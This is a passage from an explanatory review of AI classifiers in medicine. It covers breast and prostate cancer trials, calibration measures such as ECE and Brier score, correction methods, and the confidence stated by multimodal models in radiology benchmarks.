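Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but the known total was 7.9 per 1,000 with AI support and 6.8 without. Roughly one woman per 1,000 in the AI group therefore had a cancer found that would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Some of these cancers would have grown and been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached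 the lymph nodes. Slow-growing cancers also tend to have these features, so detection rates at the next screening round would be stronger evidence.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and do not claim statistical significance. Among the first 80,033 participants, the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

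In MASAI, the AI group had both fewer second readings and marks on the images. The marks may have helped the single radiologist find cancers that a colleague would otherwise have caught, or they may have helped most in the second readings of high-scoring examinations. MASAI can't separate these effects. The trial also did not test using the score to drop second readings with the marks switched off.

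### ScreenTrustMRI: a scan after a normal mammogram

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds breast cancers that mammograms miss, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. The Dutch DENSE trial offered it to women with extremely dense breasts, because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. ScreenTrustMRI, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, selected women by an AI score instead.

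The score, AISmartDensity, combines three kinds of network. One kind estimates a woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of existing cancer. The program puts their outputs on a common scale, averages them and adjusts for age. The result has no unit and is not a probability. Its developers set the threshold at 1.97 because 8% of women in their earlier data had scored above that.

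Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, reported the interim results. Of 59,354 women screened, 4,103 (6.9%) had a normal mammogram and a score above the threshold. The hospital invited 3,821 of them (an error left out the rest), and 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The trial assigned 652 to ordinary screening and 663 to MRI, of whom 559 had the scan.

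The scans detected 36 cancers, or 64.4 per 1,000 scans. Radiologists saw something that needed checking in 95 women and biopsied 71 of them, about half of whom had cancer. The other 24 were waiting for follow-up scans, so the count of cancers could still rise. The invasive cancers had a median size of 13 mm, and three of the 36 women had cancer in their lymph nodes.

DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans, about a quarter of the rate in ScreenTrustMRI. Salim and colleagues compare costs by assuming that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. In ScreenTrustMRI, it took about 16 scans to find one cancer, which would cost as much as 160 mammograms. In DENSE, it took 61 scans, which would cost as much as 610 mammograms. Ordinary Swedish screening takes about 200 mammograms to find one cancer.

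But nobody randomised women between selection by AI score and selection by density, so part of the fourfold difference may have other causes. The two trials took place in different countries and covered different ages. *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (DenseBreast-info, 2026) reports that 59% of the women invited in DENSE accepted, compared with 34% in Stockholm. Salim and colleagues concede that their volunteers may have had a higher risk of cancer than the women who declined, for example because of family history. An earlier test of AISmartDensity on stored mammograms had suggested a yield of at most 29 cancers per 1,000 examinations, less than half the yield of the MRI scans in Stockholm.

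Selecting women by AI score and selecting them by breast density produce different groups. Only 12% of women in the highest density category had an AI score above the threshold, and Salim and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by density might find some cancers that selecting by their score would miss.

The trial's main result appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The investigators followed the women for 27 months and counted interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes as late detections. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 late detections per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without, or one avoided for every 47 women given MRI.

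The effect is large but rests on few cases. The rates correspond to about 3 women in one group and 17 in the other, and a rough calculation from those counts puts the true reduction between about 40% and 95%. The count of late detections also appears to leave out cancers that the trial's own MRI scans found, because a quarter of those measured 17 mm or more at surgery and including them would have pushed the rate above 4.8. If so, a 20 mm tumour counts as a late detection when found at the next mammogram but not when found by the trial's MRI. This favours the MRI group but can't explain most of the difference, because Hall reports 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, which is nearly all of the 21.3 fewer late detections.

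Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, adds that cancer was detected late in just under 3 per 1,000 women whom the program classed as low-risk. These women were outside the randomised part of the trial, but the contrast with 26 per 1,000 suggests that the score identifies women whose cancers mammography tends to miss. It is not yet clear whether the extra scans prevent deaths or are worth their cost. AISmartDensity remains a research tool without regulatory approval.

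### Predicting who benefits from hormone therapy

In both screening trials, the score identified people who were likely to have cancer. Choosing a treatment is a different problem, because the patients with the worst outlook are not always the ones whom treatment helps most. Suppose a drug for prostate cancer lowers one man's risk of spread from 30% to 28% and another man's from 10% to 4%. A classifier that predicts prognosis ranks the first man higher, but one that predicts benefit ranks the second man higher, because the drug lowers his risk by six percentage points instead of two.

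Whether a drug helps a man is harder to learn than how his disease turns out, because he either gets the drug or doesn't, and no record shows what would have happened otherwise. Comparing treated with untreated men in ordinary hospital records gives a biased answer, since doctors tend to give more treatment to men with more dangerous tumours. Assigning treatment at random removes this bias.

Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built a classifier of this kind for men about to have radiotherapy. Adding hormone therapy, which suppresses male hormones, makes the cancer less likely to spread to distant parts of the body. But it can cause hot flushes, sexual problems, muscle loss and weak bones, and most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant spread. The classifier uses microscope images of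 the prostate biopsy and a few clinical facts to produce a score, called delta, that estimates how much a man would benefit from adding hormone therapy.

The developers trained this score on 2,024 men from two trials. One trial supplied the men who had radiotherapy alone and the other supplied those who also had hormone therapy, so any difference between the trials could be mistaken for an effect of hormone therapy. They set the threshold at the 67th percentile, which made the top third of scores "positive". In the tuning data, that threshold gave the largest difference in treatment effect between positive and negative patients while keeping both groups reasonably large.

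Independent statisticians tested the finished classifier on 1,594 participants in a third trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Their median follow-up was almost 15 years. The table shows how many developed distant spread within 15 years.

| Classifier result | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction in percentage points (95% CI) |
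|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) |

About ten men with a positive classifier result would need hormone therapy to prevent one case of distant spread, compared with about 200 men with a negative result. A claim that the classifier predicts benefit requires the effect of treatment to differ between the groups, and it did (p = 0.01). Showing a benefit in the positive group would not have been enough, because hormone therapy also helped the participants as a whole. The positive group did worse than the negative group after radiotherapy alone, but no worse and perhaps better when the men also had hormone therapy. A classifier that only predicted outcome would be expected to rank the groups the same way under both treatments.

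The evidence that men with a negative result can safely skip hormone therapy is weaker. The confidence interval includes a reduction of 3.7 percentage points, which some men would want. Spratt and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in how hormone therapy affected overall survival. They point out that 78% of the deaths in the trial were from causes other than prostate cancer, which makes such a difference hard to detect.

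The FDA authorised the commercial version, ArteraAI Prostate, on 31 July 2025 for predicting outcome, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a 2026 review. The external validation described in the review pooled both arms of a trial with 318 men. Pooling is a reasonable way to test how well the product predicts outcome, but it can't show who benefits from a treatment. A doctor who uses the product to decide on hormone therapy is therefore relying on the results of RTOG 9408 rather than on the FDA's authorisation.

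Doctors usually guide hormone therapy by the risk classification of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* (2026) compares the classifier with the NCCN strategy of treating men whose cancer is at the unfavourable end of intermediate risk. Using the classifier saved $12,296 per man and added 0.01 years of healthy life, or about four days. The calculation reuses the RTOG 9408 data, so it doesn't add independent evidence that the classifier works. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* is the protocol for ASTuTE, an Australian trial of an AI test for hormone therapy decisions that doctors and patients make together.

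### Acting on a rank instead of a probability

Each of these systems ranks patients and handles those above a fixed threshold differently, so none requires a patient's probability of disease.

A poorly calibrated model can still be used to select patients if it ranks them correctly. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (Strand, 2025) cites a study of Mirai, the model that selects women for same-day imaging in San Francisco. Mirai gave 15% of women a breast cancer risk of 3% or more, but half as many cancers occurred as it had predicted. If a clinic offered MRI to everyone above 3%, it would scan many women whose true risk was lower. The error would not affect a clinic that offered MRI to the 5% of women with the highest scores, as long as Mirai put the women in the right order.

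Ranking matches patients to the places available, and it also lets researchers estimate from old images what a rule would do. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that made such an estimate for a rule under which radiologists would read only the examinations that AI scored as high-risk. The rule would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A trial can then test a whole rule, as MASAI did, without converting a score of 10 into a percentage risk of cancer.

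The percentage of women with a given score who have cancer depends on how common cancer is, as with any positive result. In the study by Koch and colleagues, 46% of the examinations with a score of 10 were from women with cancer, because the researchers had deliberately included many cancers. If the program performed equally well in a population with the cancer rates of MASAI's double-reading group, the figure would be about 6% for a score of 10 and about 0.5% for a score of 9. A woman who learns that she scored 9 out of 10 could easily think her risk is much higher than that.

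The share of patients selected by a fixed threshold can vary. The threshold of 1.97 was meant to select 8% of women but selected 6.9% in the interim data. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 9.1% of the cancer-free women in Norway. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that it gave the same score to 10.6% of women at their first screening in an Australian programme. These differences are small, but a new scanner can shift scores much further. The developers of AISmartDensity trained and tested it only on images from Hologic equipment, and Strand says such models need separate validation for each type of mammography equipment.

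Selecting a fixed share of patients avoids that problem, but it sends the highest-scoring women for a scan even in a population where hardly anyone has cancer. A scan is worthwhile only if a woman's actual risk reaches the test threshold, and that risk cannot be determined from her rank alone.

The trials also report averages for everyone above the threshold. In ScreenTrustMRI, 64 of every 1,000 scans found a cancer, but a woman who scored 1.98, just above the threshold of 1.97, probably had a lower chance than one who scored 4. The average is therefore a poor guide for a woman near the threshold who is unsure whether she wants the scan. The trial offered no scans to women who scored below 1.97, so a hospital with spare scanners can't use its results to work out how many cancers it would find by lowering the threshold to 1.8.

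## Whether the reported probability can be believed

The screening trials needed the classifier only to rank patients, but the thresholds for waiting, testing and treating are probabilities. A doctor who compares a classifier's 5% with a testing threshold of 1.3% assumes that about 5 in 100 patients given that probability have the disease. Researchers can check this by running the classifier on many patients with known diagnoses and comparing the reported probabilities with the share of patients who had the disease.

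### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually compare confidence with accuracy in a reliability diagram. They sort the cases into groups, called bins, by the classifier's confidence. They then plot the share of cases in each bin that the classifier labeled correctly against the bin's average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

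Take 1,000 cases in three bins:

| Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

All three points lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, define it for $n$ cases in bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ as

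$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence. Here it is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.074, so the gap averages 7.4 percentage points.

A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. The classifier in the table is right in 82.5% of all cases, so its ECE would be zero if it reported 82.5% confidence for every case.

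The Brier score takes both problems into account. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A report of 80% therefore contributes 0.04 if the patient is ill and 0.64 if not. If 70% of such patients are ill, the average is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a report of 70%. No other report gives a lower average than the true 70%. The score also improves when a classifier separates ill patients from healthy ones. It is hard to interpret when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that ignores the image and reports 1% for everyone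 scores 0.0099, close to the perfect score of zero.

### Errors near a low threshold

In the lung infection example, the doctor orders a test if the probability of infection is above 1.3%. Suppose a classifier reports 0.5% for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, but 3% of those 1,000 are infected, and the probabilities for the other 9,000 are exactly right. The doctor tests none of the 1,000, and 3.3 more patients die than if all of them had been tested. Yet the ECE is a tenth of 2.5 percentage points, or 0.0025, which looks excellent, and the error adds only 0.00006 to the Brier score.

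Binning can hide such an error completely. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of medical image classifiers, calculates the ECE with 20 bins. If the bins are equally wide, the last one contains every case with a confidence between 95% and 100%. That includes everyone the classifier calls uninfected with a reported infection risk below 5%, whether that risk is above or below the 1.3% threshold.

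As an extreme case, suppose the classifier swaps the probabilities for two groups of 500 patients, reporting 0.5% for the group whose true rate is 3% and 3% for the group whose true rate is 0.5%. The average reported probability and the true rate across all 1,000 patients are both 1.75%, so the gap in this bin is zero, even though every patient gets the wrong action.

Each bin can instead hold the same number of cases, which makes the bins narrow where there are many cases. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) prefer this version for very overconfident models, because nearly all of these models' cases fall into the top few bins of the ordinary ECE, leaving too few in the other bins to give reliable estimates.

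Narrow bins at low probabilities require many patients. If a perfectly calibrated classifier reports 1% for 1,000 patients, about 10 should have the infection, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. An observed rate between 0.4% and 1.7% would therefore be unsurprising, and that range includes the threshold. Many public datasets are too small for such a check. One of the four medical datasets that Hekler and colleagues use has 780 images in total.

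*Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes two measures of how reliable a classifier is for scores near a given patient's. The first is the share of correct answers among past cases with similar confidence. The second combines that share with the classifier's overall predictive value, so that a handful of unusual cases doesn't dominate the estimate. A large difference between the two may mean there are too few similar cases to judge. Pulling the estimate towards the overall value can also hide a real problem in a range with few cases.

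### The leading label, all labels and the single patient

The ECE as defined above covers only the probability of the leading label. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated in this sense while its other probabilities are wrong. Suppose the chest X-ray network from the first section reports 67% pneumonia, 24% heart failure and 9% normal for each of 100 patients. If 67 have pneumonia, 9 have heart failure and 24 are normal, the confidence in pneumonia is right, but the reported probability of heart failure is almost three times the actual rate.

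Calibration of all labels is a stricter condition. Among images that get the same list of probabilities $p$, every label $k$ must occur as often as its own probability:

$$P(y = k \mid f(x) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every label } k.$$

Hekler and colleagues give this definition but use the simpler one for the leading label because it is more practical to measure. For Humpherys and Jones's patient with chest discomfort, checking only the leading label would test the 52% probability of reflux but not the 4% probability of a torn aorta, the most dangerous of the five causes.

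The two kinds of calibration can differ even with only two labels. Suppose a classifier reports "cancer" with 90% confidence for 100 patients, of whom 80 have cancer, and "no cancer" with 90% confidence for another 100, none of whom do. It is right in 180 of 200 cases, which matches its 90% confidence, but it overstates the risk of cancer by ten percentage points in both groups. Researchers can detect this error by binning patients by the reported probability of cancer instead of by confidence.

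Even when the probabilities for every label are calibrated, the probability for an individual may be wrong. Suppose a classifier reports a 5% chance of lung infection for each of 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have it. If half of the patients have weakened immune systems and a 9% risk, the other half have a 1% risk and should not have the test. The classifier is calibrated across all 1,000 patients, so a reliability diagram of its scores would not show the difference. Researchers who know which patients have weakened immune systems can check the two halves separately. They can't check the probability for a single patient, because that patient either has the infection or doesn't.

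### Why training can produce overconfidence

Training lowers a penalty that depends on the probability of the correct label. A large network can often learn to label all its training images correctly, and after that, training can reduce the penalty just by making the logits larger. With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the leading label gets a probability of 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13 if that label is correct. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02, without changing the predicted label.

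If the network labels 88% of new patients correctly, the average penalty is 0.37 with the original logits and 0.50 with the doubled ones, because the penalty for a confident error is so large. But training adjusts the weights only to suit the training images, on which larger logits always lower the penalty. This is a form of overfitting, which *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) identifies as a common source of overconfidence.

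A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known by showing that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that this is no longer true of all networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the photographs correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate at 81.8% but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues listed the design, the very large training sets and newer training methods as possible reasons, but did not test which was responsible.

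Results from ordinary photographs may not apply to medicine, where datasets are smaller and the differences between labels are subtler. Hekler and colleagues retrained four networks on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use the layers described in the first section to detect local patterns, were more accurate and better calibrated on all four datasets than the Vision Transformer and BEiT, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to the others. ResNet is an old design and ConvNeXt a recent one, so a network's age is a poor guide to its calibration on medical images.

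The direction of the error also varies. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that classifiers for retinal photographs were underconfident, while those for tissue slides were overconfident. A hospital therefore can't correct the error by always lowering the reported probability slightly.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction from the first section, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the leading label's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on cases outside the network's training data.

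This correction can work well. In Hekler and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. A temperature of 2 would also completely fix the classifier in the second section whose logits were twice as large as they should be. Its reported 0.75% chance of infection would return to the correct 8%, so the doctor would order the test.

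More flexible methods can reshape the reliability curve in almost any way. They did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on the medical datasets. This is probably because fitting a flexible curve requires many cases, while temperature scaling estimates only one number. All the methods helped less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays than with skin photographs.

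Temperature scaling can't correct every kind of error because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it treats all cases the same way. If a network is overconfident about melanoma and underconfident about harmless moles, the best temperature is a compromise that is wrong for both. The developer also chooses the temperature to suit the average case, so the adjusted probabilities may be inaccurate around a threshold of 1.3%.

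Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a change in prevalence. Suppose half of the training images showed an infection, but only 5% of the clinic's patients have one. An image given a 50% probability of infection then has only a 5% chance of showing one. Its two logits are equal, so dividing both by the same constant leaves the probability at 50%. Platt scaling can make this correction because it multiplies the difference between the logits by one constant and then adds another.

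With two labels, temperature scaling does not change how patients rank by predicted probability, so it does not change the AUC. If a model gives a patient with a tumour a lower probability of tumour than a healthy patient, changing the temperature will not reverse that order.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Improving the ranking requires new information about which cases are doubtful, and one source is whether several networks agree. For a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same design several times, each time from different random starting weights, and averages the probabilities. Five networks might all give about 95% on a clear image, but 95%, 90%, 70%, 55% and 40% on an ambiguous one, for an average of 70%. Averaging reduces the effect of networks that are overconfident about an image, and it can change which patients rank highest.

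The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same images and labels, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the radiologists who labelled the training images overlooked a certain kind of tumour, every network may assign a high probability to its absence. An ensemble of five networks also takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. And if each network is already well calibrated, their average tends to be underconfident, so the ensemble may need temperature scaling too.

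Monte Carlo dropout obtains different answers for the same image from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each image through the network perhaps 30 times, and average the results.

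Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network repeatedly with different parts switched off, but the variation between runs depends partly on how much of the network the developer chooses to switch off. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method gave roughly the same uncertainty for all inputs, even those far from the training data, where uncertainty should have been higher. Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for every weight, did give higher uncertainty far from the training data in that experiment, but larger evaluations have found it overconfident on unfamiliar images.

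Agreement between runs is also not a sure guide to whether an answer is correct. Xu and colleagues therefore penalize the model during training for answers that are wrong but certain or right but uncertain. They report better calibration on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions.

### How well the corrections hold on new images

Developers fit these corrections to images they already have, so the corrections may not suit later images. Hekler and colleagues tested this by fitting the temperature on clean ImageNet photographs and applying it to photographs with noise, blur and other defects at five levels of severity. For EVA, the correction made calibration worse on badly damaged photographs, raising the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth.

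MVC-Bench examines the same question with medical images from different collections. Its networks learned from pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, a network compares it with a phrase for each label and converts the similarities into probabilities with softmax. Sharifdeen and colleagues adapted each network to its task with 16 examples per label, adjusting only the numbers that represent the phrases. This table shows the ECE, in percentage points, for five of the 12 combinations of network and image type, without any calibration method.

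| Network and images | Accuracy, familiar data | ECE, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | ECE, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), retina | 69.2% | 4.4 | 32.9% | 33.7 |
| PLIP, tissue slides | 85.4% | 7.0 | 52.8% | 18.6 |
| QuiltNet, tissue slides | 86.7% | 6.2 | 46.5% | 28.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 73.6% | 7.8 | 74.6% | 9.0 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 65.8% | 24.0 | 79.2% | 29.0 |

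The expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on new data in all 12 combinations, and the average rose from 6.7 to 19.5 points. MedCLIP's calibration on chest X-rays got worse even though its accuracy rose by 13 points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have thought the classifier had improved. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP were both trained on medical images, but BioMedCLIP's collection was much broader, which may explain why its calibration was so much better.

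Sharifdeen and colleagues also propose their own correction, a training penalty that widens the gap between the correct label's logit and the others while keeping the gaps similar in size. It had the lowest ECE of all the methods in 10 of the 12 combinations on familiar data, but in only 4 on new data. On new data it still had a lower ECE than no correction in 8 combinations, but the average ECE fell only from 19.5 to 18.6 points. For QuiltNet on retinal photographs, it raised the ECE on new data by 8 points.

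In 30 comparisons, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the calibration methods on familiar data and again on new data. The average correlation between the rankings was −0.06, and none of the 30 showed a significant positive relationship. Choosing a method by its ECE on familiar data was therefore about as good as choosing at random. To find out which method works at a hospital, someone has to test the methods on that hospital's images.

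Changing the wording of the label phrases could also make calibration much less consistent across datasets. Of the seven wordings tested, the plain "a photo of a" gave the most stable results. Across three training runs on retinal photographs with different random seeds, the ECE had a standard deviation of only 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP but ten times that for MedCLIP.

### Multimodal models that state their confidence

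A multimodal model, such as those behind popular chatbots, takes images and text as input and produces text. Users can ask for a confidence level with an answer, but a figure such as "90%" is generated as text like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the model's basic design ensures that 90% of such answers are correct.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests these models on difficult radiology cases in a benchmark called Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE). The first version, in September 2025, had 50 cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Google's new model had reached 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs.

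RadLE 2.0 (2026) has 200 cases and also tests confidence. For every diagnosis, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models scored 758.

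That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, almost equal to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying cases to hand over to a human. The most accurate model therefore did not have the most useful confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine did particularly badly. They answered almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab plans to keep adding new models, so the ranking may soon change.

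A high score on RadLE 2.0 does not require good calibration. Each case is worth up to 10 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 2 points if it reports full confidence, because it gains 10 points 60% of the time and loses 10 points 40% of the time. It averages 1 point if it reports a lower confidence that gains or loses only 5 points. As long as gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, the best strategy is to report full confidence whenever the chance of being right is above 50% and to answer "I don't know" whenever it is below. A model that did this perfectly would report the same confidence for a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right as for one with a 99% chance, which the Brier score would penalise.

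Byun and colleagues measured calibration in eight open-weight models, using three collections of questions about medical images, such as which organ an image shows or whether there is an abnormality. For their main results, they asked each model the same question 20 times and used the agreement between the answers as its confidence. All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. The largest version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the smallest but just as overconfident. It was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, while the smallest was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 86%.

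Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on calibration, and most ways of rewording the request for a confidence worked no better than simply asking for it. Platt scaling worked much better, reducing the ECE of the stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042 on average in the medium-sized models. Byun and colleagues fitted the correction on some questions and tested it on others from the same collections, so the result doesn't show that it would work at another hospital.

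The corrected confidence may still do little to help decide which answers to check. The AUC can also measure this, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the AUC of the medium-sized models' stated confidence was between 0.52 and 0.60, and Platt scaling left it unchanged. At 0.52, confidence barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, so the correction can do little more than replace an overconfident number with the model's average accuracy.

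Byun and colleagues added a second signal, which compares the model's answers before and after a change to the image. An answer that barely depends on the image is more likely to be a guess based on the wording of the question. Adding this signal raised the AUC by 5.3 percentage points on average across the eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions.

A model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it used the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an experiment that masked the part of a chest X-ray showing the finding. If a correct answer changed, it had depended on that region. In the models that used the image, average confidence was lower for correct answers that changed than for those that stayed the same. A radiologist who trusted only the most confident answers would therefore tend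 to favour answers that did not depend on the visible finding.

### Training a model to state a better confidence

Developers can also train the stated confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, had a model answer each question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its confidence. They repeated this with a black image in place of the real one and with different wrong answers to choose from. If the black image lowered the model's accuracy, the training pushed its confidence down by a similar amount.

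They trained Google's MedGemma, a small medical model, on questions from one collection and tested it on that collection and two others.

| Questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used for training) | 81% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | 46% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA (new, hardest) | 23% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

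On the familiar questions, the ECE got slightly worse, but the confidence became far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rival method that combines answers given under more and less cautious instructions had an ECE of 0.050 on these questions and an AUC of 0.69. Senoglu and colleagues explain that such methods achieve a low ECE by keeping the confidence close to the average accuracy. A doctor who wants to know which answers to check would be better off with the method that has the higher ECE, because its confidence is better at picking out the wrong ones.

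On the hardest new questions, by contrast, the ECE fell by almost three quarters, but the AUC was 0.51, barely above chance. Training had made the model less confident overall without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This ability also improved much less on PMC-VQA than on the training collection, so only part of what the model learned carried over.

Confidence is harder to define for a whole radiology report, because the report may be only partly right. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2026) trained MedGemma to follow each chest X-ray report with a confidence from 0 to 10. This confidence was meant to predict an automatic score for how well the report matched a radiologist's. A confidence of 7 therefore predicts a match score of 0.7, not a 70% chance that the report is safe to use.

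Training reduced the ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and the automatic score from 0.14 to 0.43. On chest X-rays from a collection not used in training, the ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034. That is the most encouraging result for new data among these studies, though a low ECE alone doesn't show that the model's confidence was higher for good reports than for bad ones.

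Three clinicians rated 50 of the reports sentence by sentence. When the confidence was used to identify reports in which most of the clinicians accepted every sentence, the AUC was 0.49 before training and 0.61 after. The confidence was somewhat informative after training, but a hospital that used it to decide which reports to check would still miss many bad ones.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a version that gives a confidence for each sentence. The radiologists' reports supported 42% of its 6,317 sentences, 56% of the 2,106 sentences with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and 64% of the sentences with a confidence of 10, of which there were only 53.

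## What changes when the scanner, software or patients change

In MVC-Bench, every combination of network and image type was worse calibrated on new data than on familiar data. The same can happen in a hospital that hasn't changed its classifier, for example when it buys a scanner, updates the scanner's software or starts to serve different patients. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the images or patients a model was developed on and those it is later used on. The right correction depends on whether the disease has become more or less common or the images have changed.

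### When the disease becomes more or less common

Suppose a winter outbreak raises the share of a hospital's chest X-ray patients who have a lung infection from 5% to 20%. If X-rays of infected patients look the same as before, and so do those of uninfected patients, the classifier still ranks patients equally well, and any fixed threshold on its score keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. But its probabilities are now too low because they reflect a population in which only 5% were infected.

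Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. The probability of a label, given an image, is proportional to how often such images occur among patients with that label, multiplied by how common the label is. Only the second factor has changed. The hospital can therefore multiply each label's probability by the label's new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. With old prevalences $\pi_k$ and new prevalences $\pi'_k$,

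$$p'_k = \frac{p_k \,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j \,\pi'_j/\pi_j}.$$

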